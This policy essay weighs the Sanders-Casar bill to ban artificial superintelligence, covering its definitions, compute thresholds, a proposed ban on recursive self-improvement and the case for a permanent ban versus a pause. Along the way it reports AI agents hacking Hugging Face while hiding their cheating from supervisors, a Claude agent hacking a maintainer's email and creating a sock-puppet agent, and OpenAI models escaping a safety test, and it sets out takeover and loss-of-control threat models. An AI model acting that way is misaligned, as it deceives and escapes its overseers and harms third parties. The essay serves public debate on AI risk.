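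The ban on superintelligence and its precursors is permanent. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the sponsors promise to "temporarily pause" advanced AI, but the pause has no end date. It would last until the department is staffed and has issued its rules, which could happen while alignment remained unsolved. A president who wanted development to resume could name a friendly secretary, hire quickly and issue weak rules. A president who disliked the department and left its posts empty would prolong the pause, so opponents of regulation would have to set up the regulator before training could resume.

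Companies would also gain only limited freedom when the pause ended. They could train above 10^25 operations again, but no resulting model would be allowed to have any of the six precursor characteristics. Models that are good at programming tend to be good at AI research too, and every large model now learns to program. The permanent ban on precursors might well restrict the leading companies more than the pause.

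Company decision-makers, and individuals acting independently, could face up to 20 years in prison for a reckless violation. Other employees could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit its intellectual property and other assets, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Recklessness in criminal law usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone intended to build a forbidden system. That standard suits a technology whose abilities can surprise its developers, because if prosecutors had to prove intent, any developer could claim to have been surprised. It would also expose a research director to prosecution for going ahead after one colleague had emailed a concern.

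### Three systems against the definitions

A ban's definition of what it forbids should exclude harmless systems and cover dangerous ones early enough to prevent harm. A chess engine, a drug-design model and a current coding agent are useful test cases for a definition because each is better than most people at something.

| Definition | Chess engine | Drug-design model | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
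| Outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | No | No | No |
| Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks (3 September) | No | No | Arguably yes |
| Exceeds humans across most domains (23 September) | No | No | Depends which humans |
| Shows any of the six precursor characteristics | Almost certainly not | Possibly | Yes |
| Took at least 10^25 operations to train | No | Usually not | Probably |

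Chess engines are the easy case, because although they have beaten the best human players for more than twenty years, they do so in only one domain and need far fewer than 10^25 operations. Even so, a loose reading of "modify its own functions" might cover AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess in 2017 by playing against itself. The capacity to deceive humans would more clearly cover Pluribus, a poker program that beat professional players in 2019 partly by bluffing. Neither program could realistically lead to superintelligence, so a court would probably ask whether a listed trait counts by itself or only in a system that could lead there.

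The drug-design model is a harder case. In an experiment published in 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, took a model they used to avoid toxic molecules and set it to generate them instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. Nobody made any of them, and making a nerve agent is much harder than designing one, so how much the model would help a weapon-maker is debatable. But a ban on systems that help to design chemical weapons could plausibly cover it, although it works only in chemistry and used a tiny fraction of the compute that would trigger the pause.

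The coding agent meets the precursor test in several ways. The summer's attack on Hugging Face was an unauthorised cyberattack. Axios reports that the agents also tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions, which looks a lot like deception. The sponsors say that today's models can also "automate research to build smarter AI".

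A coding agent that can use a chess engine and a protein model as tools is better than any person at chess and at predicting the shapes of proteins. Whether it exceeds humans "across most domains" then depends on whether the "system" is the model alone or the model with its tools. The September 3 wording would have covered the combination through its clause on easy modification, which the later summary lacks.

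### The objection that the ban covers present models

Del Schlangen made the sharpest version of this objection in Reason on 19 November, starting from the first precursor characteristic, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. People can disagree about how much acceleration counts as great, but "automate" has no such qualifier, and the sponsors say in their own press release that today's models automate research. Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw the AI that the leading companies are already developing because of what those systems could do, rather than any harm they have done.

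A court might read the words more narrowly and decide that automating "the process" of research means doing all of it, from choosing the question to interpreting the results. No released system does that reliably. Judges also give a press release much less weight than the text of a law. But an executive who risked 20 years in prison would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading, and the company's lawyers would probably tell it to stop.

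The sponsors seem to want this result, at least in part. In their release, Casar promises that the bill would "immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", such as the ability to develop biochemical weapons or to replace people in developing new AI. A law can immediately halt only abilities that systems already have, so the sponsors' answer to Schlangen is probably that current models are already too dangerous in some respects and that companies should remove the dangerous parts. The new department would supervise the removal, so a company could in principle keep its product and lose only the forbidden capabilities.

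Removal might work for some traits. A developer can leave papers on dangerous pathogens out of the training data, although a determined user might put them back by fine-tuning. Removal is much less likely to work for AI research, because writing the code that trains a model is much like writing any other complicated code. A company could train its agent to refuse such requests, but the bill forbids the capacity, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that a refusal leaves the capacity in place.

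The two halves of the bill are also hard to reconcile if the precursor ban covers present models. The pause would bar companies from deploying unreleased systems, which implies that systems already on the market could stay there. Read literally, the precursor ban would make it a crime to possess many of those systems. A court might treat the pause as evidence that Congress did not mean to outlaw existing products. The sponsors could remove the doubt with one sentence that either exempts models released before the law took effect or ties each trait to a measured level of ability, set above or below that of today's models depending on whether they intend to ban them.

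Other critics object to the permanence of the ban and to America acting alone. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, wants an AI agency and accepts that the country may need a temporary pause, perhaps of several years. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, argues that a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far. His objection to America acting alone still applies, but part of his complaint no longer does, because he was responding to the wider definition of 3 September and to a post on X claiming that all American AI development would stop.

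The bill would make it American policy to pursue international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere, and the new department would work on this with the State Department. The domestic ban would not wait for these efforts. Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people, including in the tech industry, resist a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. According to Roll Call, he replied that letting companies set limits by their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That supports mandatory rules, but it doesn't address the worry that a Chinese company would continue development.

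Some of the companies' employees support the bill, though not always in terms that imply a permanent ban. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity, called a ban on developing superintelligence a positive change "for the foreseeable future", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Someone could hold that view and still prefer a ban that expires unless renewed.

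### How a compute threshold wears out

The compute threshold avoids these arguments about meaning, since a run either reaches 10^25 operations or does not. But a run of that size produces a more capable model each year as methods improve. If the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run of C operations produces a model that would have needed C × g^t operations at the start.

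*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^25 operations two years after the law takes effect would match one that needed 3.6 × 10^26 when it took effect. If the gain is only twofold a year, the model would match one that needed 4 × 10^25. Over five years, the total gain would be 7,776-fold at the higher rate and 32-fold at the lower.

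The gap between the threshold and today's best models may also be smaller than people assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. A company that stays just under a fixed threshold of 10^25 would therefore need at most a tenfold gain in efficiency to match most of those models. That would take about 15 months if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or about 40 months if it doubles each year. Kaplan gave only an upper limit, so some of these models might be near 10^25 or below it.

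The sixfold figure probably overstates the rate of progress during a pause. Ho and colleagues measured it while companies were running enormous experiments, and some improvements may only appear at a scale that the pause would forbid. AI agents that help with research could raise the rate, however. A rate between twofold and sixfold seems a fair guess, and even a twofold rate would leave an unadjusted threshold badly out of date within a few years. Some of the gains would also add to the overhang, because developers could use them in much larger runs as soon as the pause ended.

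A regulator could lower the threshold as training methods improve, but it would then have to watch far more people and would cover more harmless work. If methods improved sixfold a year, holding the ability of permitted models constant for two years would require cutting the threshold from 10^25 operations to about 2.8 × 10^23, slightly less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A hundred chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, could finish such a run in about a month, and many universities and small companies can get hold of that many chips. The lower threshold would also cover models like ESM3, a protein-design model that the original threshold would exempt. EvolutionaryScale, an American start-up, trained ESM3 in 2024 using about 10^24 operations.

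It therefore matters a great deal who can adjust the threshold. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the secretary of the new department would do so every year. A secretary who supported the pause could correct the threshold quickly, but one who opposed the pause could presumably raise the number enough to exempt most companies. The pause would also depend on the threshold from the first day, but nobody could adjust it until the Senate confirmed a secretary.

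Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chose differently in a 2025 bill that would make developers submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. Their threshold is 10^26, and any new definition the energy secretary proposed would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If Congress did nothing, the threshold would stay at 10^26 even as models below it became more capable. By Kaplan's figures, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have fallen below it from the start.

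### A ban on AI that builds better AI

Thresholds become outdated because research continues, so some people would rather restrict the research itself. Casar has moved in this direction. In early November he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement), and he later told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract some Republicans. He had already told reporters in September that the larger bill targeted recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Schlangen points out that the larger bill uses the term only once and that its sponsors never defined it.

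Recursive self-improvement is hard to define well. Common Dreams describes it as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. A company could satisfy a law written that way by having one engineer approve each step and otherwise carrying on much as before. A law against any AI help with AI research would forbid engineers at every laboratory from using the programming tools they use all day. A useful definition would fall between these two and would probably have to depend on how much AI speeds up research.

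People can roughly estimate that speed-up. Shortly before Casar's post, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research and development accounted for most of the acceleration. A skinny bill could in principle set a limit on such a figure. But the estimate depends on the company's internal data and on a judgement about how fast progress would have been without AI's help, and a company near the limit would dispute both.

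A ban on recursive self-improvement would also leave human researchers free to improve training methods, so the compute threshold would still become less effective over time, though more slowly. Preventing this would require restricting what people may study, as some treaty proposals would, and that would intrude on science far more than anything Sanders and Casar have proposed.

### Prospects in London and Washington

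The main aim of Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, in the British parliament, is also to prevent the development of "artificial superintelligence systems" within the UK and beyond, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI favours the two-level approach that Sanders and Casar took. In December 2025, its founder, Andrea Miotti, told The Epoch Times, in a report carried by California Insider, that countries could prohibit superintelligence "and restrict its precursors, while leaving untouched many benign specialised AI applications".

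A British ban would affect one important company, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but Google could move the work to California. Sobel's bill is unlikely to get enough parliamentary time to pass without the government's support, and it is mainly a way to make ministers state a position.

The American bill looked just as hopeless in September, with Republicans in control of Congress. On 3 November the Democrats won both houses. The next day Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the bill's original House sponsors, called for the party to put a pause and a superintelligence ban at the top of its agenda on "day 1". The Senate version is still in the Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee, and the House version is in the Oversight and Government Reform Committee. Unless they pass before this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to introduce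 them again.

A reintroduced bill would get a friendlier hearing but still need 60 votes in the Senate and then the president's signature. Donald Trump said of superintelligence at the United Nations in September that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in". The remark may be less definite than it sounds, because in the same speech he ordered federal documents to call all AI "super intelligence", apparently unaware that the word had a narrower meaning. But Executive Order 14409 also rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, and the new department would do something close to that. The sponsors would probably need enough votes to override a veto. Even some campaigners who share their fears have not endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach" was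 needed.

The skinny bill is probably the more likely of the two to reach a vote. Hawley's support for mandatory testing shows that at least one Republican senator will back binding rules for frontier models, but requiring tests before release is much less restrictive than banning the research that produces those models.

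## The argument for a permanent ban

Sanders and Casar would let their pause on advanced AI end, but they put no end on their ban on superintelligence. The reasoning for treating superintelligence that way has four steps:

1. If anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, it will probably escape human control, and nobody will be able to undo the harm.
2. Nobody can show in advance that a superintelligence is safe, and perhaps nobody ever will.
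3. A halt that ends on a set date ends whether or not anyone has learned to show this.
4. So only a halt with no end date meets the danger.

These steps support a conditional halt and a permanent ban equally, since neither has an end date. The choice between them depends on whether people could ever show that a superintelligence is safe. If they might one day, the law should allow for it. If they never can, a condition in the law only gives some official the chance to announce, wrongly, that developers have met it.

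### Would superintelligence escape control?

The best-known case for this view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Kraus (2025) lays out their argument and disputes it in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI models as "grown, not crafted". When ordinary software misbehaves, a programmer can find the faulty line and fix it. In Persuasion's *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares explains that developers understand the process that tunes a model's trillions of numbers, but not the finished result, so there is no line to fix when a chatbot threatens a reporter. The two argue that training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to behave as though it wants things, as a chess program behaves as though it wants to win.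 What it ends up wanting may not be what the developers rewarded. Evolution, for example, favoured people who survived and had children, but their descendants crave ice cream. A superintelligence with strange goals would have little reason to keep people around, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to win any conflict, because it could think thousands of times faster than people and copy itself in minutes.

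Yudkowsky and Soares think the harm would be permanent because developers would get only one attempt. Engineers face a similar problem with space probes, because they often discover a fault after launch, when nobody can reach the probe. Adler, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses that they do not think alignment is impossible, only that people may not get the repeated tries they would need. Tom Reed, summarising a 2026 interview on AI safety, writes that developers who produce a weak model notice and try again, but that they may not be able to recover from a serious enough failure of alignment.

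Paul Christiano has a similar fear, based on what current models do. He helped invent the technique of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces three lectures he gave in Toronto that November. He sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems with their own goals would decide what happens on Earth and nobody could stop them. He thinks the odds would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

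Christiano's main worry is that when companies train models to get high scores, the models learn to cheat. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) retells one of his examples, from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a task, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, where programmers share their work. When the code's maintainer got in the way, the agent hacked the maintainer's email and created a second agent, which posed as a user and vouched for the request.

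Christiano thinks the July attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the models did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. The GitHub agent did treat a person as an obstacle, but it had no such ambition either, since the models in both cases were only trying to complete the task in front of them. That ambition might never appear. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) largely shares Christiano's fears but points out that a model might seize control of its own grading, collect its reward and have no further use for power.

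Christiano calls any figure for the risk a subjective opinion, and his own figures have changed quickly. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. On the November podcast he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. In between, he had been struck by AI's progress in mathematics and computer science and by evidence that AI had roughly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic. Both are good reasons to expect superintelligence sooner, but they have much less to do with whether people could control it.

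Geoffrey Hinton, who introduced the lectures, compared controlling a superintelligence to "asking a five-year-old child to supervise an extremely tough adult". Most sceptics would accept that a child can't restrain an unwilling adult, but they doubt that developers would end up with a superintelligence that resists control.

Kraus gives several reasons for that doubt. Evolution had no engineer to stop the process, test the results and change them, whereas AI companies do this constantly. Even a misaligned system might fail to take over if cheap AI models read its messages, if companies protected their models better, or if billions of other AI agents opposed it. Kraus also thinks Yudkowsky and Soares never explain why AI should jump from being weak enough to study safely to being strong enough to kill everyone. If abilities grow in small steps, developers will get many tries with systems that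 are almost dangerous.

Events since have partly tested the book's scenario. Its fictional AI, Sable, can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, by the time it finishes training. Kraus found it implausible that Sable's developers do no real safety testing and that no government has meaningful rules. In November 2026, as Understanding AI reported, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. By then companies were running safety tests and politicians in Washington and London had proposed bans, so Kraus was right that the world would not reach that point without responding to the danger. However, OpenAI's models escaped during a safety test.

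Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, gave the lowest estimate of the danger. In a 2025 debate transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.01%, a number he later said he had made up on the spot. He argued that nobody had shown concretely how extinction would happen. He wasn't alarmed by AI that improves AI either, because he said every general-purpose technology helps to make more of itself, as iron tools helped people make better iron, and none has grown out of control. His opponent, Max Tegmark, answered that people have always been part of these feedback loops and have limited their speed. He compared a loop without people to a nuclear explosion.

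Ball also doubted that any company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. That became less reassuring in the summer of 2026, when two models attacked Hugging Face, one of them a model that OpenAI had not released.

Tegmark put the chance of losing control above 90% if governments let companies release superintelligence without regulation. He cited a calculation, made with three graduate students, of how often people could keep control through a chain of AI systems, each supervising a slightly stronger one. He said this method failed 92% of the time even in the most optimistic case. The published results are less pessimistic, with supervision succeeding roughly half the time in a debate, one of the four games modelled.

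Many experts hold views between these two. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, notes that many of them put the chance of extinction at around 10%. If that figure is right, the word "probably" in the first step is wrong, but the argument could work without it. A 10% chance of killing everyone would be a strong reason to stop for some years, but a weaker reason to stop forever, because the chance might fall during the halt.

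### Can anyone show in advance that a system is safe?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks the risk from superintelligence can never fall far enough to justify building it. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they spend money on it, but nobody has done so for the control of superintelligence. For the hardest case, an AI that keeps improving itself, he argues that when the risk is extinction "there is no such thing as partial safety".

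The mathematics behind such claims goes back to Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that no program can examine any other program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a particular property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reprints the proof, which starts by assuming that a perfect safety checker exists. For any program, someone could write a second one that runs the first to the end and then does something harmful. The second program is harmful only if the first eventually finishes, so the checker's verdict on the second would reveal whether the first finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

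Strictly, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Real computers have limits, so someone could in principle check every case, but there are far too many. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) classes the task as "coNP-complete", meaning it is a kind of problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. Proving a system safe requires ruling out every bad prompt, since even one would make it unsafe. At eight bits per character, there are about 10^96 possible prompts of just forty characters, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

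These results are about a checker that works on every possible system and never makes a mistake. Neither requirement is necessary. Only the AI that a company wants to build needs to be certified, and Yampolskiy himself says that people can fully verify a simple tic-tac-toe program. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but argue that developers could assemble a system from operations already proved to be aligned, so that the guarantee comes from the design.

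*The Alignment Trap* reports that if even one safety rule is missing from the training data, the set of safe systems has zero volume, so training would practically never produce a safe system by chance. This is a problem for training a system and hoping it turns out safe, but much less of one for designing it to be safe. Whole numbers also have zero volume among all numbers, yet people use them every day because they choose them deliberately. Melo and colleagues' approach still needs a function that captures what people value, which nobody has written, and it doesn't help with today's models.

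Jan Leike, then a head of AI safety at OpenAI, rejected the demand for perfection, saying that the real world has only "good enough" and "not good enough". *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion piece in Scientific American by the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt, quotes this reply. Hunt thinks a superintelligence would exploit any gap, however small. In the same piece, Yampolskiy takes a softer position than in his paper, telling Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%, which is better than nothing.

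Whether "good enough" is a coherent standard depends on how the risk changes over time. If a superintelligence had a 1% chance of escaping control every year, the chance of escape within a century would be about 63%, and Yampolskiy would be right that partial safety only delays the disaster. If the yearly risk started at 1% and halved each year, as people and their AI systems learned, the total risk would never reach 2%. Leike's standard therefore makes sense only if developers can show that the risk will keep falling, which is harder than showing that it is low today.

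Yudkowsky once warned against declaring alignment impossible, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes at length. Such a claim covers every design that anyone will ever think of, so one counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky says he has only ever meant the feeling that "I can't see any way to do that", not a proof of impossibility. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of impossibility theorems, also leaves open whether people could control an AI by means other than direct orders, and calls for more research on the question.

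The second step of the argument is therefore well supported for present methods. The "perhaps ever" has much less support, because the theorems rule out a universal, infallible test, but nobody has shown that ending a halt would require one.

### Ball's objection and Tegmark's reply

Ball had another objection to a ban, which does not depend on his low estimate of the danger. He argued that finding out whether a superintelligence is safe requires building it, or at least big parts of it, and studying it in a confined setting. Under a ban, only a specially approved group could do that, giving it a monopoly on the technology, perhaps as a global government cartel. Ball added that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators ask a manufacturer to show that a plane's parts meet particular standards, not to prove that the plane will never crash, and nobody knows what the equivalent would be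 for a system that can do almost anything.

Tegmark replied that working this out should be the company's job. The government would set the level of risk it accepted, and the company would have to make its case to independent experts. He gave the example of nuclear reactors, whose designers must calculate that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years before they may start building. He conceded that nobody could yet make such a case for superintelligence, and said that waiting 20 years, if necessary, would be better than rushing and failing.

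Tegmark also cited thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects around 1960. He said it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The usual estimate is about 10,000 worldwide. Very few were in the United States, because an American regulator, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the drug without better evidence. Her refusal supports his argument for approval in advance better than the figure he gave.

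Neither example fully answers Ball. A drug company can try a medicine on a few volunteers because a bad result harms only them, and a reactor designer can calculate the odds of an accident because physicists understand fission. An AI developer cannot calculate what a model grown through training will do, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the first trial of a superintelligence could harm everyone.

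In 2025, Tegmark's institute asked for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. If scientists can't agree without testing a superintelligence, and nobody may build one to test, the ban never ends. Ball meant this as a reason not to ban superintelligence, but a supporter of a permanent ban could use it just as well. Voters would get a permanent ban after politicians had promised them a temporary one. Exempting a research group would allow testing, but it would create the monopoly that Ball fears, and the group could lose control of what it built.

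The other option is to gather evidence without building a superintelligence, for example by studying weaker models. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI which is safe to test is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone, so success with the first proves little about the second. Kraus doubts that the divide is so sharp. If he is right, tests on weaker systems would be informative and a regulator could relax the halt in stages. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a conditional halt would in effect be permanent unless someone found a different method.

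Ball described another way a conditional halt might never end. He worried that a panel with a broad brief, and with union representatives among its members, might vote against a safe model because it would eliminate jobs. He said he would not worry much about a law under which the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because he expected the justices to find unanimously that it was not.

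### A pause can be renewed and a ban can be repealed

The third step holds for a law's text but not necessarily for the policy, since Congress could keep renewing a pause or repeal a permanent ban in its first year. In practice, though, the Senate's 60-vote rule favours whichever outcome the law sets as the default.

Supporters of a permanent ban claim that it does more than change the default. They argue, for example, that companies would have no deadline to prepare for. This benefit is real but modest, because companies plan around when they expect a halt to end, whatever the law says. If investors thought that Congress had a 20% chance of repealing a ban in any given year, they would expect it to last five years on average, the same as a five-year pause. Not knowing the exact year would still make it riskier to buy chips early, since they could become outdated before the ban ended. That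 risk would be smaller if companies could use the chips to run existing models in the meantime.

Another claim is that a permanent ban would attract less lobbying because it would have no expiry date to fight over. Tegmark said in the debate that Washington now has more AI lobbyists than drug and fossil-fuel lobbyists combined. They would keep lobbying if Congress passed a permanent ban, and could press for repeal every year or for a favourable definition of superintelligence. But they would find it harder to win because delay would no longer help them. An expiry date also helps campaigners for restrictions, who can use it to get the public's attention.

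The last advantage of a permanent ban is that it could create a fixed norm. Companies and scientists might come to treat superintelligence as something decent people don't build, whereas a pause implies that building it will be fine in a few years. Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark, argues for such a norm in Keep the Future Human. He calls for "things we simply won't do" and compares them to the limits on eugenics and weapons of mass destruction. Such a norm could survive a change of government better than a statute could.

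A permanent ban could also outlast the reasons for it. Ball's example was the Food and Drug Administration, which tests medicines on large groups because its founders assumed that a disease is much the same in everyone. Researchers now think many cancers need treatment designed for the individual patient, but the people who run large trials have an interest in keeping the old system. A ban on superintelligence would gain defenders too, some of whom would have other reasons to keep it after the danger had passed.

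A conditional halt would bring most of the same gains, since it also has no expiry date to prepare for or lobby over. The main difference is that Congress would decide when to end a permanent ban, rather than an official whom a hostile president could appoint. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether legislators under pressure from companies would judge the evidence better than a panel of scientists, and on how much would be lost if they refused to end the ban when the evidence supported ending it.

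### Never, or not until it is safe

Most people who call for a ban do not want it to last forever. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that it cannot. They expect that researchers will eventually find much more efficient ways to build AI, or that some rogue group will get around the ban. They would use the time to make people more intelligent through biotechnology, until scientists were good enough to get superintelligence right at the first attempt. They want humanity's descendants to explore the stars. On another page, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, they suggest that eighty years "might well be enough".

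Christiano wants companies to stop advancing frontier AI until their security and alignment methods are ready, according to Mowshowitz. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an "indefinite pause" on the largest training runs at a conference in New York in November 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that Hendrycks would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein model, and let companies keep selling access to their existing models. Hendrycks said that he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that companies blocked them for years. If Congress enacted his proposal with no end date or condition for lifting it, the pause would be a permanent ban.

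In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) argues for something closer to a permanent ban than a pause. He wants people to close the gates to superintelligence and instead build AI that remains a tool. Part of his case is the risk of losing control, which alignment research could in principle address. But he also objects to building a new species that would replace people, and even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could leave people with nothing to do.

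Tegmark reported similar motives among the people who signed the 2025 statement. Some religious leaders saw superintelligence as an affront to human dignity. Others, from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders, feared that workers would end up living on handouts from the government or a few technology companies. These objections would remain even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. People who held them could still sign the statement because it also required "strong public buy-in", which would let the public refuse a superintelligence that scientists had approved.

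The difference matters most for how much power a government would need to enforce the ban. On the same panel as Hendrycks, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that even a training pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, part of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that restricting one research programme is "a drop in the bucket" for governments that already regulate so much. But they guess that holding humanity at its present level forever would require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". They can believe both because they expect the ban to end. Someone who wants superintelligence never to exist can't argue that a ban would add little to government power without also addressing the control that a permanent one might require.

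## The argument for a pause that ends

Most people who call for a ban on superintelligence expect governments to lift it one day. Supporters of a pause would write its end into the law from the start, and they give three reasons. Researchers, regulators and legislators could use a fixed period for work that they cannot do properly during a race. Companies and governments will accept a halt more readily if they know when it ends. And a country that pauses can later choose to resume or keep waiting, but it would lose that choice if it lost control of a superintelligence.

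These reasons pull against each other on length, because researchers would nearly always like more time and governments would sooner agree to less.

### The debate of 2023

Some months after the 2023 open letter, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing AI among people who all thought the technology was dangerous. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the organisers could not find anyone to defend the simplest proposal, a six-month pause starting at once, although many participants had signed the letter. Most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause might delay nothing. Chips would have improved by the time it ended, and the companies most careful to obey would have lost ground to the least careful.

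Alexander describes two more promising versions. In a "surgical" pause, the leading companies stop just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have the most advanced models to study, and resume shortly before their rivals catch up. In a "regulatory" pause, which David Manheim proposed, companies stop until the government has set up an agency to check new frontier models, much as the Food and Drug Administration checks medicines. Sanders and Casar's pause is close to the regulatory version, since it would end once the new department had staff and rules.

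If one company is far enough ahead, it can carry out a surgical pause without anyone else's agreement. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls this "burning a lead". The size of the lead limits how long the pause can last. Finke's treaty proposal assumes the United States is about seven months ahead of China. If so, American companies could stop for at most about seven months without falling behind, and any longer pause would need China to stop too.

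### What researchers could do with the time

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares pausing then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those faults directly, and Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he would use the time for alignment, testing, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and running the companies more carefully.

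Recent research gives some idea of what a pause of a year or two could achieve. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, Anthropic, August 2026) reports that AI agents working as alignment researchers reduced ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If this carried over to frontier models, people could repair many known faults in a few months. But each of the ten failures had a score that the agents could try to improve. Nobody has a score for the failure that Yudkowsky and Soares fear most, in which a model behaves well until it is strong enough not to.

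AI is much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would score that well roughly one time in 25, so even the 60% is weak evidence of judgement. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, although models had improved at almost everything else in those three months.

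Training a model to behave well in one setting also may not help much in another. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape the character of Claude, the company's model, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But good behaviour sometimes carries over. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training models directly on cases like those in the test also improved their scores, but not their results in separate audits. Researchers are only beginning to learn when good behaviour will carry over.

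A six-month pause would probably be long enough for a lot of repair work. Anthropic has tried a small version of a pause, postponing the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei said the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That count does not measure how serious the issues were.

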